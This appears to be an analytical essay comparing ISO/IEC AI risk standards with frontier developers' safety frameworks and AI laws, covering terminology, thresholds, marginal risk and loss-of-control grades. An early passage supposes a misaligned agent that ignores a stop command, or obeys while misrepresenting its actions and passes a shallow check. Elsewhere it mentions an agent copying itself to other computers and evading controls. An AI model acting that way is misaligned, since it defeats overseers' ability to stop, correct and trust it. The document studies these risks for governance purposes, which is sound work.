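They propose to grade loss of control by severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). A "deviation" causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. They derived these grades by plotting 12 scenarios from the literature, using economic impact as a crude stand-in for both severity and persistence, and they describe the boundaries as inexact.

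TS 8200 can express part of this scale. Its "cost of control" includes the resources spent on controlling a system and the effects on its surroundings, so a very high cost roughly corresponds to bounded loss of control. But its definition of an out of control state does not depend on how many people are in danger. Both a robot vacuum cleaner that has lost its Wi-Fi connection and an agent running on thousands of stolen servers could meet it. The permanent case fits even less well. When a system fails to reach the state its controller wanted, TS 8200 suggests returning it to its original state, for instance with a reset, which is impossible if nobody can find the computers the model is running on.

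A more serious problem is that the word "cannot" in the definition, read literally, covers only a system that is unable to respond. Stix and colleagues list both ordinary malfunctions and misalignment as triggers for loss of control. A misaligned agent might receive the stop command, process it correctly and keep running. It might also obey every command while misrepresenting what it is doing. It would then fail the condition about showing its state but would not be in an out of control state, because it can still execute instructions. An evaluator who checked only whether the agent stopped on command would pass it.

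The two documents also emphasize different safeguards. TS 8200 defines control points, the parts of a system's interface where a controller can act on it. Stix and colleagues focus on limiting where and for what purpose people deploy the system, which resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, and what it has permission to do. In the scenario, the company could deny its research agent a means of payment and a connection to outside networks, so that it couldn't rent computers. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company could adopt these limits as additional controls, but it would have to think of them itself.

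### Threats and vulnerabilities from information security

Information security has long dealt with people who mean harm, so its vocabulary, ISO/IEC 27000, is a natural place to look for the missing terms. The *Trustworthiness characteristics matrix* lists definitions of "threat" and "vulnerability" from only one SC 42 document, ISO/IEC TR 24028. That document took its definition of "vulnerability" (a weakness that a threat can exploit) from ISO/IEC 27000.

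These terms suit the cyber scenario well. The flaw in the water utilities' software is a vulnerability, the criminal group is a threat, and together they explain how the attack happens. But the developer has to change its point of view, because security teams normally use these words to protect their own organization, and here the vulnerable asset belongs to somebody else. TR 24028 helps because it changed the definition of "asset" that it borrowed from another standard. The original covered anything of value to "the organization", while the TR 24028 version covers anything of value to "a stakeholder", which would include a town's water supply.

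The terms are less useful outside cybersecurity. TR 24028 lists people as an example of an asset, so a population's lack of immunity to a new pathogen could be called a vulnerability, but few public health officials would find that description helpful. "Threat" works better because it at least prompts an analyst to consider who might want to cause harm.

The larger difficulty is that information security protects only information. ISO/IEC 42001 repeats ISO/IEC 27000's definition of it as the preservation of the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. If a customer asks a chatbot for help with a nerve agent and gets it, the developer's data may remain confidential, intact and available, and the security team could truthfully report no incident.

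Neither "threat" nor "vulnerability" covers the model's ability. The threat is the person, whom the model makes more dangerous, and the vulnerability is the victim's weakness. Adding "vulnerability" would name the cyber event. With TS 8200 added as well, seven links would be named, 15 would have general terms, and the abilities behind cyberattacks and CBRN weapons would still have no usable term.

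### What a vocabulary permits and what it prompts

A defender of the standards could reject the scoring. The definition of a risk source is broad enough to include a terrorist or a talent for virology, and Annex C of ISO/IEC 42001 states that its list is not "intended to be exhaustive". On this view, the two boxes are empty only because of the rule that the name of a link doesn't count, and without that rule both would be scored as general.

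General terms also last longer. If SC 42 had listed the specific dangers people worried about in 2022, the list would now look dated, but "risk source" still covers an agent that copies itself to other computers.

The defence is right that a developer with an existing threat model could translate it into ISO/IEC terms and lose little, provided it added its own definitions of dangerous abilities and malicious use. A regulator who knew the subject could follow the result.

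But people also use a list of risk sources to find risks they haven't thought of. A team listing a new model's dangers from the definition of a risk source alone could include biological weapons, but the definition gives it no particular reason to. A team given headings such as "malicious users" and "dangerous abilities" has to write something under each one, even if only to explain why the model couldn't help anyone do harm.

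The manipulation column of the table is the best evidence that such prompts are easy to add, because its named links come from a few sentences of guidance in ISO/IEC 42001. The underlying definitions fit election interference no better than they fit pathogens, so the difference is that the drafting committee mentioned elections. A few similar sentences on weapons and cyberattacks would improve several marks without changing any definitions.

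How much this matters depends on who is using the standards. The largest developers employ specialists who already know to consider biological weapons. A small company about to release a model that anyone can download may have no such specialist and might rely on the standards' headings. The table can't show how either would behave. A better test would be to give the standards to teams that had never read a safety framework and count how many of the four risks they wrote down.

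## What published comparisons with safety frameworks found

Researchers have so far compared the standards with developers' existing safety frameworks rather than testing them on new readers. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta step by step with ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894. They also drew on ISO/IEC Guide 51 and on ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, and took their definitions from ISO 31073, the current risk vocabulary. They left out ISO/IEC 42001 because it is a management system standard, which covers how an organization runs its processes as a whole, not only risk management.

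The published comparisons concluded that the standards and the frameworks each have something the other lacks. The standards have a mature structure and vocabulary but are abstract and predate frontier AI. The frameworks have concrete rules for dangerous models but leave basic matters unstated, often including what the developer means by "risk".

### Pairs of terms that do not match

The ISO/IEC standards and the safety frameworks both run roughly from finding risks to deciding what to do about them, but four important pairs of corresponding terms differ in meaning.

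| Term in the standards | Meaning | Nearest term in a safety framework | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk criteria | The terms of reference for judging how significant a risk is | Capability threshold | A threshold measures what a model can do, and leaves open how likely or how bad the harm is |
| Risk identification | A process for finding and describing risks | A fixed list of risks, such as CBRN weapons and cyber offence | A list can miss a danger that nobody has named yet |
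| Risk evaluation | Comparing the results of risk analysis with the risk criteria | Model evaluation, which means testing a model | Testing belongs to the earlier step of risk analysis |
| Risk treatment | Any process of modifying a risk | Mitigations or safeguards | Treatment includes options that protect only the company |

The standards name no particular risks, but they do direct an organization to record the limits of its knowledge when identifying them. The frameworks mostly start from a list of risks and include little about how the company would add to it. Some do give tests for what belongs on the list. Ziosi and colleagues report that OpenAI requires a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. A slow decline in voters' ability to tell real news from fake might fail the "measurable" and "instantaneous" tests, but a team following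 ISO 31000 could record it and note that nobody knows how to measure it.

Still, a fixed list has an advantage that the standards lack, because a team that starts from one can't forget biological weapons.

In ISO's vocabulary, risk "treatment" includes transferring a risk to someone else or simply accepting it. A company that buys insurance against lawsuits over its model has therefore treated its own risk, even though the public is no safer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses "mitigation" instead, to exclude those two options. This choice follows Guide 51, which uses "risk reduction".

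They also noticed some less obvious ways that shared terms could cause confusion. In cybersecurity, threat modelling means working out what could attack a system, but frontier developers often use the term for working out what harm their system could do to others. Risk managers use "likelihood" as a synonym for probability, while statisticians use it to mean how well a set of assumptions fits the data. Many people who build frontier models have the statistical meaning in mind.

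### How "evaluation" can mislead

AI developers and readers who know ISO 31000 may understand the word "evaluated" differently. Suppose a developer announces, "We evaluated the model for biological risk before release." A reader who knows ISO 31000 would assume that the company had estimated how likely a biological disaster was and how many people it might kill, and had compared the answer with a limit. The developer may mean only that the model answered 300 virology questions and got 62% right. In ISO terms, the company would then have done some risk analysis but not begun risk evaluation.

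The opposite confusion is also possible. An auditor who asks for the results of the risk evaluation may want a record of who compared the risk with which limit and what they decided, but receive a spreadsheet of test scores.

Ziosi and colleagues warn about this confusion, and their comparison suggests why it is harmful. The standards expect risk estimation between testing and deciding, in which someone turns the findings into a level of risk. The frameworks tend to compare test scores directly with a threshold instead. Where a company uses several kinds of test, Ziosi and colleagues found it unclear how the company combines the results.

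A score can't replace that estimate, because equally capable models can pose very different risks. For example, two models might both get 62% on the virology questions, but one company sells its model only to hospitals it has vetted, while the other lets anyone download its model and strip out the safeguards.

### Thresholds in numbers and in words

Aviation and nuclear regulation offer examples of risk criteria. The US Federal Aviation Administration wants failures that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" to occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single plane. Ziosi and colleagues note in *Open Problems* that the British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

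Frontier developers mostly state their thresholds in words, by describing an ability or a catastrophe to avoid. The 2025 memo found that they rarely explain why they chose those thresholds. Anthropic came closest to an explanation, by modelling its safety levels loosely on the US biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It was also unclear whether the levels within one framework are comparable across risk areas. A "high" rating in biology may stand for a quite different combination of probability and harm than a "high" rating in cyber offence.

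The comparison with aviation is a little unfair. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling. They argue that nuclear and aerospace engineers can usually specify in advance how a system might fail, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose model in open-ended settings. Aviation also has a natural unit of exposure in flight hours, while it isn't obvious whether the equivalent for a chatbot would be a year, a user or a conversation.

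Setting a limit on risk is easier than measuring whether a model is within it. A company can state how much risk it would accept even if its estimates are poor, so outsiders at least know what it is aiming for. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at SaferAI, a French non-profit, take roughly this approach in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. They observed that company policies generally "do not build upon or reference" the risk management literature. As a first step, they suggest describing a harmful event in words and setting a maximum probability for it, such as a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Ideally a regulator would choose the figure, as in aviation.

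*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* also shows how ISO's term, "risk criterion", and the developers' term, "capability threshold", could fit together. The company first sets a limit on risk, then derives from it pairs of measurable thresholds, one for danger and one for safeguards. If a model reaches the danger threshold, the company must meet the safeguard threshold. In the paper's invented example, a model that scores 60% on a test of hacking skill requires a specified level of security, which keeps the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% per year. The 60% score is the capability threshold, and the 1% limit is the risk criterion. If a developer published only the 60%, readers would not know how much risk it was willing to accept.

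Campos and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation connecting the two figures is the weak point. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to supply this calculation in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. For each kind of attack, they calculate the yearly harm with and without AI by multiplying the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success. They then multiply the difference, which is the harm that AI adds, by an exposure factor that depends on how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for ordinary public access through the company's servers.

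In the earlier example of attacks on water utilities, a model added one successful attack every two years. If each attack did $200 million of damage (another invented figure), the model would add $100 million of expected harm per year. Restricting it to trusted customers, with an exposure factor of 0.2, would reduce that to $20 million. A model that anyone can download could have an exposure factor above 1.

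Anterola and colleagues showed that capability can in principle be translated into risk for cyber offence, using values for attack volumes, success rates and exposure that they describe as illustrative. Their starting point, an estimate of $500 billion a year for global cybercrime damage, is also uncertain. They give a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, while losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. For biological weapons, where the most deaths are at stake, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support any figure.

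### Marginal risk and its baselines

Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with a new model and the risk in a baseline without it. Ziosi and colleagues found that OpenAI used the idea explicitly and that Microsoft and others seemed to rely on it. Safety standards more often distinguish inherent risk, the risk before any safeguards, from residual risk, the risk that remains after them.

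It makes sense to measure the risk a model adds, because withholding a chatbot protects nobody if a library book gives the same help with a poison. But the result depends on the baseline. Suppose that 5% of beginners can complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with textbooks and a search engine, 20% with a company's previous model, 22% with its new model and 25% with a competitor's existing model. The new model adds 17 percentage points compared with textbooks and a search engine, two points compared with the company's previous model, and nothing compared with the competitor's.

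In *Open Problems*, Ziosi and colleagues report that developers have used all of these kinds of baseline, and they warn of a "boiling frog" dynamic, essentially what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) similarly criticizes frameworks that compare new models with earlier AI models rather than with a world without AI. The competitor baseline seems the worst, because one careless company can lower the standard for all the others.

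European transport regulation has a similar principle that a new system must be at least as safe overall as existing ones. But it allows no increase in risk, whereas a marginal test usually allows a small one. A new train also tends to replace an old one, while a downloaded model stays in circulation after its successor appears.

ISO/IEC 23894 mentions changes in existing risks but doesn't specify a baseline, so adopting its vocabulary wouldn't settle this. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards require developers to state which definition of risk they use and, if they use marginal risk, what baseline they measure it against.

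### What each side could borrow

The memo found several practices in the frameworks that are rare or absent in the standards. One is the evaluation trigger, a sign that a company should test a model more thoroughly. Microsoft first looks for early indicators of a dangerous ability and investigates in depth only if it finds them. This saves effort, since a full study of whether a model could help a beginner in a laboratory might take months. Some developers also give a model extra tools during testing, so that the results reflect what customers could build with it.

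General risk standards also rarely include testing by outsiders. ISO 31000 asks organizations to consult other people, but consulting an expert on a finished report is different from letting that expert try to break the model. Meta's framework fixes three possible outcomes in advance: stopping development, not releasing the model, or releasing it. Anthropic's framework attaches a set of safeguards to each level.

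Ziosi and colleagues also list incident reporting as a gap, noting that ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 don't explicitly address it. The gap is real but narrower than their memo suggests, because ISO/IEC 42001, which they left out, has controls on receiving reports of harm and telling users about incidents. Their finding on external testing is firmer, since an auditor for ISO/IEC 42001 does not have to test any models.

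The standards, however, are stricter than most of the frameworks about what happens after a company adds safeguards. Guide 51 calls for a second risk evaluation then, so choosing a safeguard and deciding to release the product are separate decisions. Microsoft's framework made this distinction clear, but most of the others did not. The standards also require an organization to give risk management enough people and money, which most of the frameworks barely mentioned.

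Guide 51 also ranks safeguards. Designers should first make the product inherently safe, then add protective devices, and rely on warnings to users only as a last resort. In *Open Problems*, Ziosi and colleagues apply this ranking to frontier AI. The closest equivalent to inherently safe design is removing dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Early evidence suggests that this can work for complex scientific knowledge but not for simpler tendencies such as toxic language. The ranking therefore applies only partly to frontier AI, but a regulator could still use it to ask a company that relies mainly on its terms of service to prevent misuse why it doesn't use higher-ranked safeguards.

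### How far to trust the comparisons

The 2025 memo compares five frameworks, all from American companies or their subsidiaries. It gives no scores, so readers can't tell how large a difference is or whether other researchers would have seen it. It also compares public texts that have different purposes. A standard describes a whole process, while a framework contains what one company chose to publish about its process. Ziosi and colleagues repeatedly acknowledge that when a framework doesn't explain how the company chose a threshold, the company may have a long internal document that does. Outsiders can seldom check this. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, external assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because no standardized audits exist.

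The safety frameworks also change quickly. The memo used version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, but Anterola and colleagues date version 3.0 to September 2025, a month before the memo came out. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026. Findings about a particular company's wording therefore need to be checked against its current framework, though the mismatched pairs of terms depend less on any one version.

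Several of the memo's 23 authors work for organizations that write or promote standards, and none lists a frontier developer as an employer. James Gealy, its second author, edits an ISO/IEC standard on testing language models and co-edits the European standard on AI risk management, according to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models*. People who draft standards know best what the clauses mean, but they may also be more likely than a developer's engineers to see a departure from the standards as a fault in the framework.

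In a larger study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria. The totals ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, and all of them scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would tolerate. The memo describes the same weaknesses under risk identification and risk criteria. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had become weaker in later versions without a clear explanation.

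This is less independent than it looks, because the scoring study takes its criteria from the proposal by Campos and colleagues. Three of them co-wrote the study, and Campos also co-wrote the Oxford memo. A low score means that a framework is far from that proposal, not necessarily that it is unsafe. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. This may be the most telling figure, because it depends less on the proposal's ideal and suggests that much of the shortfall concerns things at least one competitor has already promised to do.

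### Whether to extend the standards or write new ones

Most of these researchers want to build on existing approaches. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan propose learning from nuclear power and aviation "instead of reinventing the wheel". Campos and colleagues name ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 among the documents that frontier developers could draw on.

The fullest attempt at an extension is the Berkeley profile, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025). It adapts ISO/IEC 23894 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework into practices for developers of general-purpose models. It is organized by NIST's four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), and a separate document matches its guidance to clauses of ISO/IEC 23894.

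The profile supplies much of what Annex B of ISO/IEC 23894 lacks. It calls for developers to identify foreseeable misuse and abuse, and it lists cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It also calls for tracking important risks "even if they cannot yet be measured", so a risk doesn't have to be measurable to be listed. This is good evidence that frontier risks can be added to the existing structure without replacing it, but it doesn't show that developers will use the result.

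*Open Problems* gives reasons to doubt that additions will be enough. Ziosi and colleagues followed the standards' structure and vocabulary more closely than most, organizing the paper by the steps of ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 and pointing readers to ISO/IEC 22989 for AI terms. But they gave Guide 51 priority on content because they wanted risk to mean harm to people, and they replaced "treatment" with "mitigation". They listed 39 unsolved problems and sorted them by type. In 12, people broadly agree on what to do but don't do it. Eight reflect a lack of scientific or technical consensus. In the largest group, with 19, frontier AI challenges established risk management or doesn't fit it. One example is how to set the boundaries of a risk assessment for a model that thousands of other products contain.

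A shared vocabulary would probably help most with the first 12, since companies could more easily see who was falling short. It can do little for the other 27 until someone works out better methods. The paper concludes that neither the existing standards nor current AI safety practices are sufficient alone, and by design it proposes no solutions.

In *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), ANSI, the American standards body, invited experts to help write a separate "specialized, fit-for-purpose framework" for the most advanced general-purpose systems. Speed is one argument for a new, smaller forum. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) rates a group of like-minded governments high on responsiveness and expertise but low on legitimacy, and suggests that such a group would suit work on safety thresholds. It gives SC 42 as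 an example of the globally inclusive alternative.

Neither camp proposes to abandon the basic steps of identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating risks, but they disagree about what is wrong with the current standards. If the standards merely omit attackers and dangerous capabilities, a profile or an amendment can add them. If the fault is the assumption that every system has an intended use that a company can assess before anyone else builds on the system, the drafters would have to rewrite the clauses on scope and context, and a new document might be quicker. The 39 problems point towards the second diagnosis for scope and methods, but give little reason to replace the definitions as well.

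## How far developers' own documents use the standards

The frameworks in those comparisons were mostly voluntary. Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they deal with international standards. Companies that had never read an ISO document now have a reason to, so the frameworks of 2026 are a fairer test of the standards' influence than those of 2025.

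### What the laws ask about standards

California's SB 53 requires a framework from companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. Each framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in a public database of AI laws, lists the first subject as incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", but the clause names no particular standard.

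The bill also requires so little that, read literally, it would let a developer write that it had studied ISO/IEC 23894 and found nothing worth using. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

But the act does make careless claims risky. A developer must comply with the framework it publishes and may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about its compliance, though the act excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. If a company claimed to meet ISO/IEC 42001, the state could check the claim clause by clause, but a claim that the standard had influenced the company's thinking would be much harder to check.

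The act's own definitions take little from ISO. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. This uses risk in the harm sense and adds numerical thresholds. The incident must also involve one of a few listed behaviours, which do not include manipulating voters. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", so criminals who used a model to attack water utilities but directed each step themselves might fall outside the definition.

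The law also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from 2027, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" in the light of technical developments and "widely accepted national and international standards". An ISO standard could therefore influence which developers the law covers, but the department isn't required to reconsider what counts as a catastrophe.

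New York took a similar route with its RAISE Act. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2025), written while the New York bill was awaiting signature, found many similarities between the two. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI policy research group GovAI, says companies' safety frameworks served as a foundation for both state laws and for the EU AI Act. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American bills with foreign rules up to June 2026, concludes that the state proposals that became law were the modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice.

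The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more detailed. It serves as proof of compliance only until a harmonized European standard is available. A developer that signs it must write a safety and security framework and report on its models to the European Commission.

METR, a non-profit organization that tests models for dangerous abilities, turned these requirements into a template with example wording for companies to adapt (METR, 2025). Its section on risk assessment has headings for risk identification, risk analysis and risk acceptance determination, and later headings cover mitigations and monitoring after release. ISO 31000 has almost the same sequence, so a developer that fills in the template will follow most of the ISO steps, even without knowing the standard. The code's term "acceptance determination" is also clearer than ISO's "risk evaluation", which can be confused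 with testing a model.

### Grades for four frameworks

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The table grades the 2026 documents of four of them. All four are American or have American owners, and none of the twelve is Chinese, so the grades don't show whether developers elsewhere follow ISO more closely.

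The documents are OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which the company announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The grades for Meta's framework are based on its introduction and its governance chapter, which describes the risk process from start to finish.

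A document counts as citing the standards if it names one of the ISO/IEC AI standards or ISO 31000, but security standards don't count. The vocabulary grade depends on six terms: risk source, risk criteria, risk treatment, residual risk, hazard and controllability. The structure grade depends on whether the company's process follows the ISO steps.

| Document | Version | Citation | Vocabulary | Structure |
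|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | May 2026 | Yes: ISO 42001, once | Slight: "residual risk" | Strong: identification, analysis, acceptance, mitigation |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | 3.1, April 2026 | None | Slight: "residual risk", with a definition | Strong: also reassesses risk after mitigation |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | 3.4, July 2026 | None | None: "leftover risk" | Partial: most steps, but the last weighs risks against benefits |
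| Meta, *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* | 2, April 2026 | None | Slight: "residual risk", "controllability" | Partial: works backwards from catastrophic outcomes |

The grades involve some judgement, especially for structure, because nearly any sensible risk process includes finding, analysing and responding to risks. A strong grade means that a reader who knows ISO 31000 could follow the document easily, not that the company took its process from ISO.

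### One citation and one popular term

OpenAI describes its approach to frontier risk as "informed by" new national and international standards for managing AI risk, and names NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO 42001. It also lists METR's original proposal for responsible scaling policies and "industry best practices". These sources match the three categories in California's SB 53 of national standards, international standards and industry practices. The passage, which is the only one in the document to mention ISO 42001, is most likely OpenAI's response to the law's clause on standards, because OpenAI states that the document serves as its framework under that law.

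xAI's framework also refers to ISO/IEC 42001. But when the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, looked at an earlier version, it found no formal process for identifying risks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) describes a document that sorts scenarios by how easily people could abuse the model, by the model's bad tendencies, such as deceiving users, and by abilities that are useful for both good and harm. It also set figures for deaths and economic damage, which is closer to ISO's idea of risk criteria than most developers have come. Citing a standard and working in the way it describes seem to be nearly unrelated habits.

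Four of the six terms (risk source, risk criteria, risk treatment and hazard) don't appear in any of the graded text. "Residual risk" is the only one in common use, and three of the four companies use it. Google DeepMind defines a residual risk assessment as evaluating the risk that remains after "all planned mitigation strategies have been implemented". ISO Guide 73 defines residual risk as the risk remaining after risk treatment, which can include buying insurance. Google DeepMind's version is nearer to the one in Guide 51, the guide for product safety standards, which concerns harm to other people and defines residual risk as what remains after measures to reduce it.

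Only Meta's framework uses the term "controllability". In it, Meta promises to publish results from tests of "adversarial robustness and controllability" but doesn't define the term. Meta also plans a separate document on how its models should behave, including "acquiescence to shutdown", which suggests a meaning close to ISO's, that a person can intervene in how the system works.

OpenAI's highest tier for loss of control includes a model that can "operate autonomously for extended, sustained periods of time". The company evidently uses "autonomously" in its everyday sense of working without help, whereas ISO/IEC 22989 reserves autonomy for systems that can change their own goal.

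### Process and organization

Google DeepMind follows the ISO process most recognizably of the four, but names no ISO standard. Its staff identify risks, then assess what a model could do without safeguards, which they call "inherent risk", a term auditors and bankers also use. They add mitigations, assess the risk again and decide whether to accept it. Version 3.1 of its framework has separate headings for choosing safeguards and for judging whether they are enough, a distinction that Ziosi and colleagues found unclear in most of the earlier frameworks.

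The document gives much less detail on who does all this. Its governance chapter is a single paragraph, which promises clearly defined responsibilities without naming any post. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, also calls that chapter thin and notes that the framework relies heavily on internal judgement.

By contrast, Anthropic's policy uses none of the six terms, but its governance chapter would look familiar to an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor. A named officer is responsible for carrying out the policy and making sure the work has enough resources. Staff can report breaches anonymously, the company reviews its own implementation, and the board approves changes, which Anthropic records in a public log. An outside firm is to check about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. The policy limits this review to "procedural compliance, not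 substantive outcomes", and an ISO certificate has the same limit.

These arrangements closely resemble a management system, so the certificate may have influenced them, but there are other possible explanations. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, before ISO/IEC 42001 existed, and companies in many industries have compliance officers and whistleblowing channels.

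Meta's staff choose a catastrophic outcome, work out the scenarios that could produce it, and then list the abilities a model would need to make a scenario possible. In ISO terms, they go from consequence to event to risk source, whereas ISO/IEC 23894 starts from objectives and sources. Meta's order makes it hard to overlook the public, because every analysis begins with a disaster. This order probably makes it harder to notice an ability that nobody has yet connected to a disaster, though Meta also runs workshops to look for new outcomes.

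Meta also uses "threshold" in an unusual way. Its managers "assign a risk threshold" to a model, meaning a rating such as high or critical. Most risk managers use the word for a limit that a rating might exceed.

### The documents for regulators

Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to answer California's question about standards, which its *Responsible Scaling Policy* does not address. Anthropic said when it announced the framework in December 2025 that it would cover SB 53 and other legal requirements, while the *Responsible Scaling Policy* would stay voluntary and express what the company considers best practice. The announcement doesn't mention ISO.

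In its voluntary policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". In a footnote, the company says it uses the term "in its plain meaning rather than adopting any specific statutory definition", and it leaves thresholds like California's to its compliance documents. An accident that seriously injured 51 people could meet California's threshold but would fall far short of the policy's meaning. The ISO/IEC standards don't define catastrophe, so they provide no basis for deciding which meaning is better.

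OpenAI also has two documents. The older *Preparedness Framework* describes the company's own approach, and OpenAI notes that its definition of catastrophic risk may differ from the one in the newer *Frontier Governance Framework*. The newer document uses "systemic risk" for both the Californian and the European concepts.

Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments, last updated in July 2026, lists the company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate among its methods of risk assessment (Anthropic, 2026). The page's section on contributions to technical standards mentions NIST, the Frontier Model Forum, the Cloud Security Alliance and a few other groups, but not SC 42. A company can't join SC 42 directly, which may be part of the reason.

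### Security standards are a separate matter

A search for "ISO" in developers' documents finds more security standards than AI standards. OpenAI names one AI standard and four for security and privacy: ISO 27001 on managing information security, 27017 on cloud services, 27018 on personal data in public clouds, and 27701 on privacy. In October 2024, Anthropic said its plans for protecting more dangerous models included a council of executives who would follow a "risk-based approach aligned with ISO 27001 standard", according to the policy's public version history.

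These citations have little to do with a vocabulary for AI risk. Business customers commonly ask any software supplier for ISO 27001, and a payroll company might cite it in the same words. OpenAI says its security programme is "aligned with" the four standards and lists its ISO 27001 certification as evidence, but it says its approach to frontier risk is only "informed by" ISO 42001. It also has a certificate for ISO 42001, which it doesn't mention here.

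The security standards still matter for catastrophic risk, because a thief who copies a model's weights can remove its safeguards. OpenAI also borrows vocabulary from them. It aims to protect the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" of its critical assets, the same three properties ISO/IEC 27000 uses to define information security. This is a better example of borrowed ISO language than anything OpenAI takes from the AI standards.

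Even for security, developers look outside the ISO standards to specify how much protection a dangerous model should have. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both use security levels from RAND, an American research institute. The levels rise with the capability of the attacker a company is trying to stop, from amateurs to the best-resourced states. Google DeepMind recommends level 4 for a model that could fully automate the work of its AI research teams. ISO has no equivalent term. ISO 27001 leaves each organization to decide which attackers to plan for, so an outsider can't tell from a certificate whether a company could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

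### A biological weapons threshold, word by word

The working vocabulary comes from developers' own risk definitions, such as OpenAI's second risk tier for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches this tier if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. The assistance is compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, and a novice is anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field.

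"Counterfactual" is a term from statistics and philosophy for what would have happened otherwise. Researchers can measure it much as they would test a drug, by giving one group of novices the model and another group only ordinary tools. They call the difference between the groups' results "uplift", a word OpenAI uses for the whole set of tiers.

"Threats" comes from biodefence, where the word means the pathogen or poison itself. ISO/IEC defines a threat as a potential cause of an unwanted incident, so a reader using that definition would think first of the person making the pathogen or poison. The next tier includes a "threat vector" comparable to a new "CDC Class A biological agent", which refers to the American public health agency's ranking of possible bioweapons (the agency calls the groups categories).

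The 2021 baseline comes from AI safety practice and is meant to exclude help from recent chatbots. OpenAI's legal document uses the label "tier", which fits the language of the EU code and which regulators would recognize. The sentence under that label repeats OpenAI's own test, the "High" threshold in its earlier Preparedness Framework of April 2025.

The only technical word in the sentence with its own entry in ISO/IEC 22989 is "model".

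The tiers for loss of control draw on different sources. OpenAI defines the risk as an inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which follows the EU code's wording. It then adds conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, which is the list of crimes in California's SB 53. AGORA's text of SB 53 refers to a model "evading the control" of its developer or user, while OpenAI writes "evading the controls". In ISO/IEC 42001 a control is a measure such as a filter or an approval step, so a model that slipped past one filter would have evaded a control even if people could still shut it down. OpenAI probably didn't intend a difference, and a regulator would no doubt read the phrase in light of the law.

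The ISO terms are more useful for comparing companies. The next table sorts three developers' thresholds for help with weapons by the links in the ISO/IEC 23894 chain, and adds the model's ability and the baseline.

| Link | OpenAI, tier 2 | Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Novices with a basic relevant background | People or groups with basic technical backgrounds | Actors with low to medium resources |
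| Ability of the model | Meaningful counterfactual assistance | Significant help | Uplift in reference scenarios |
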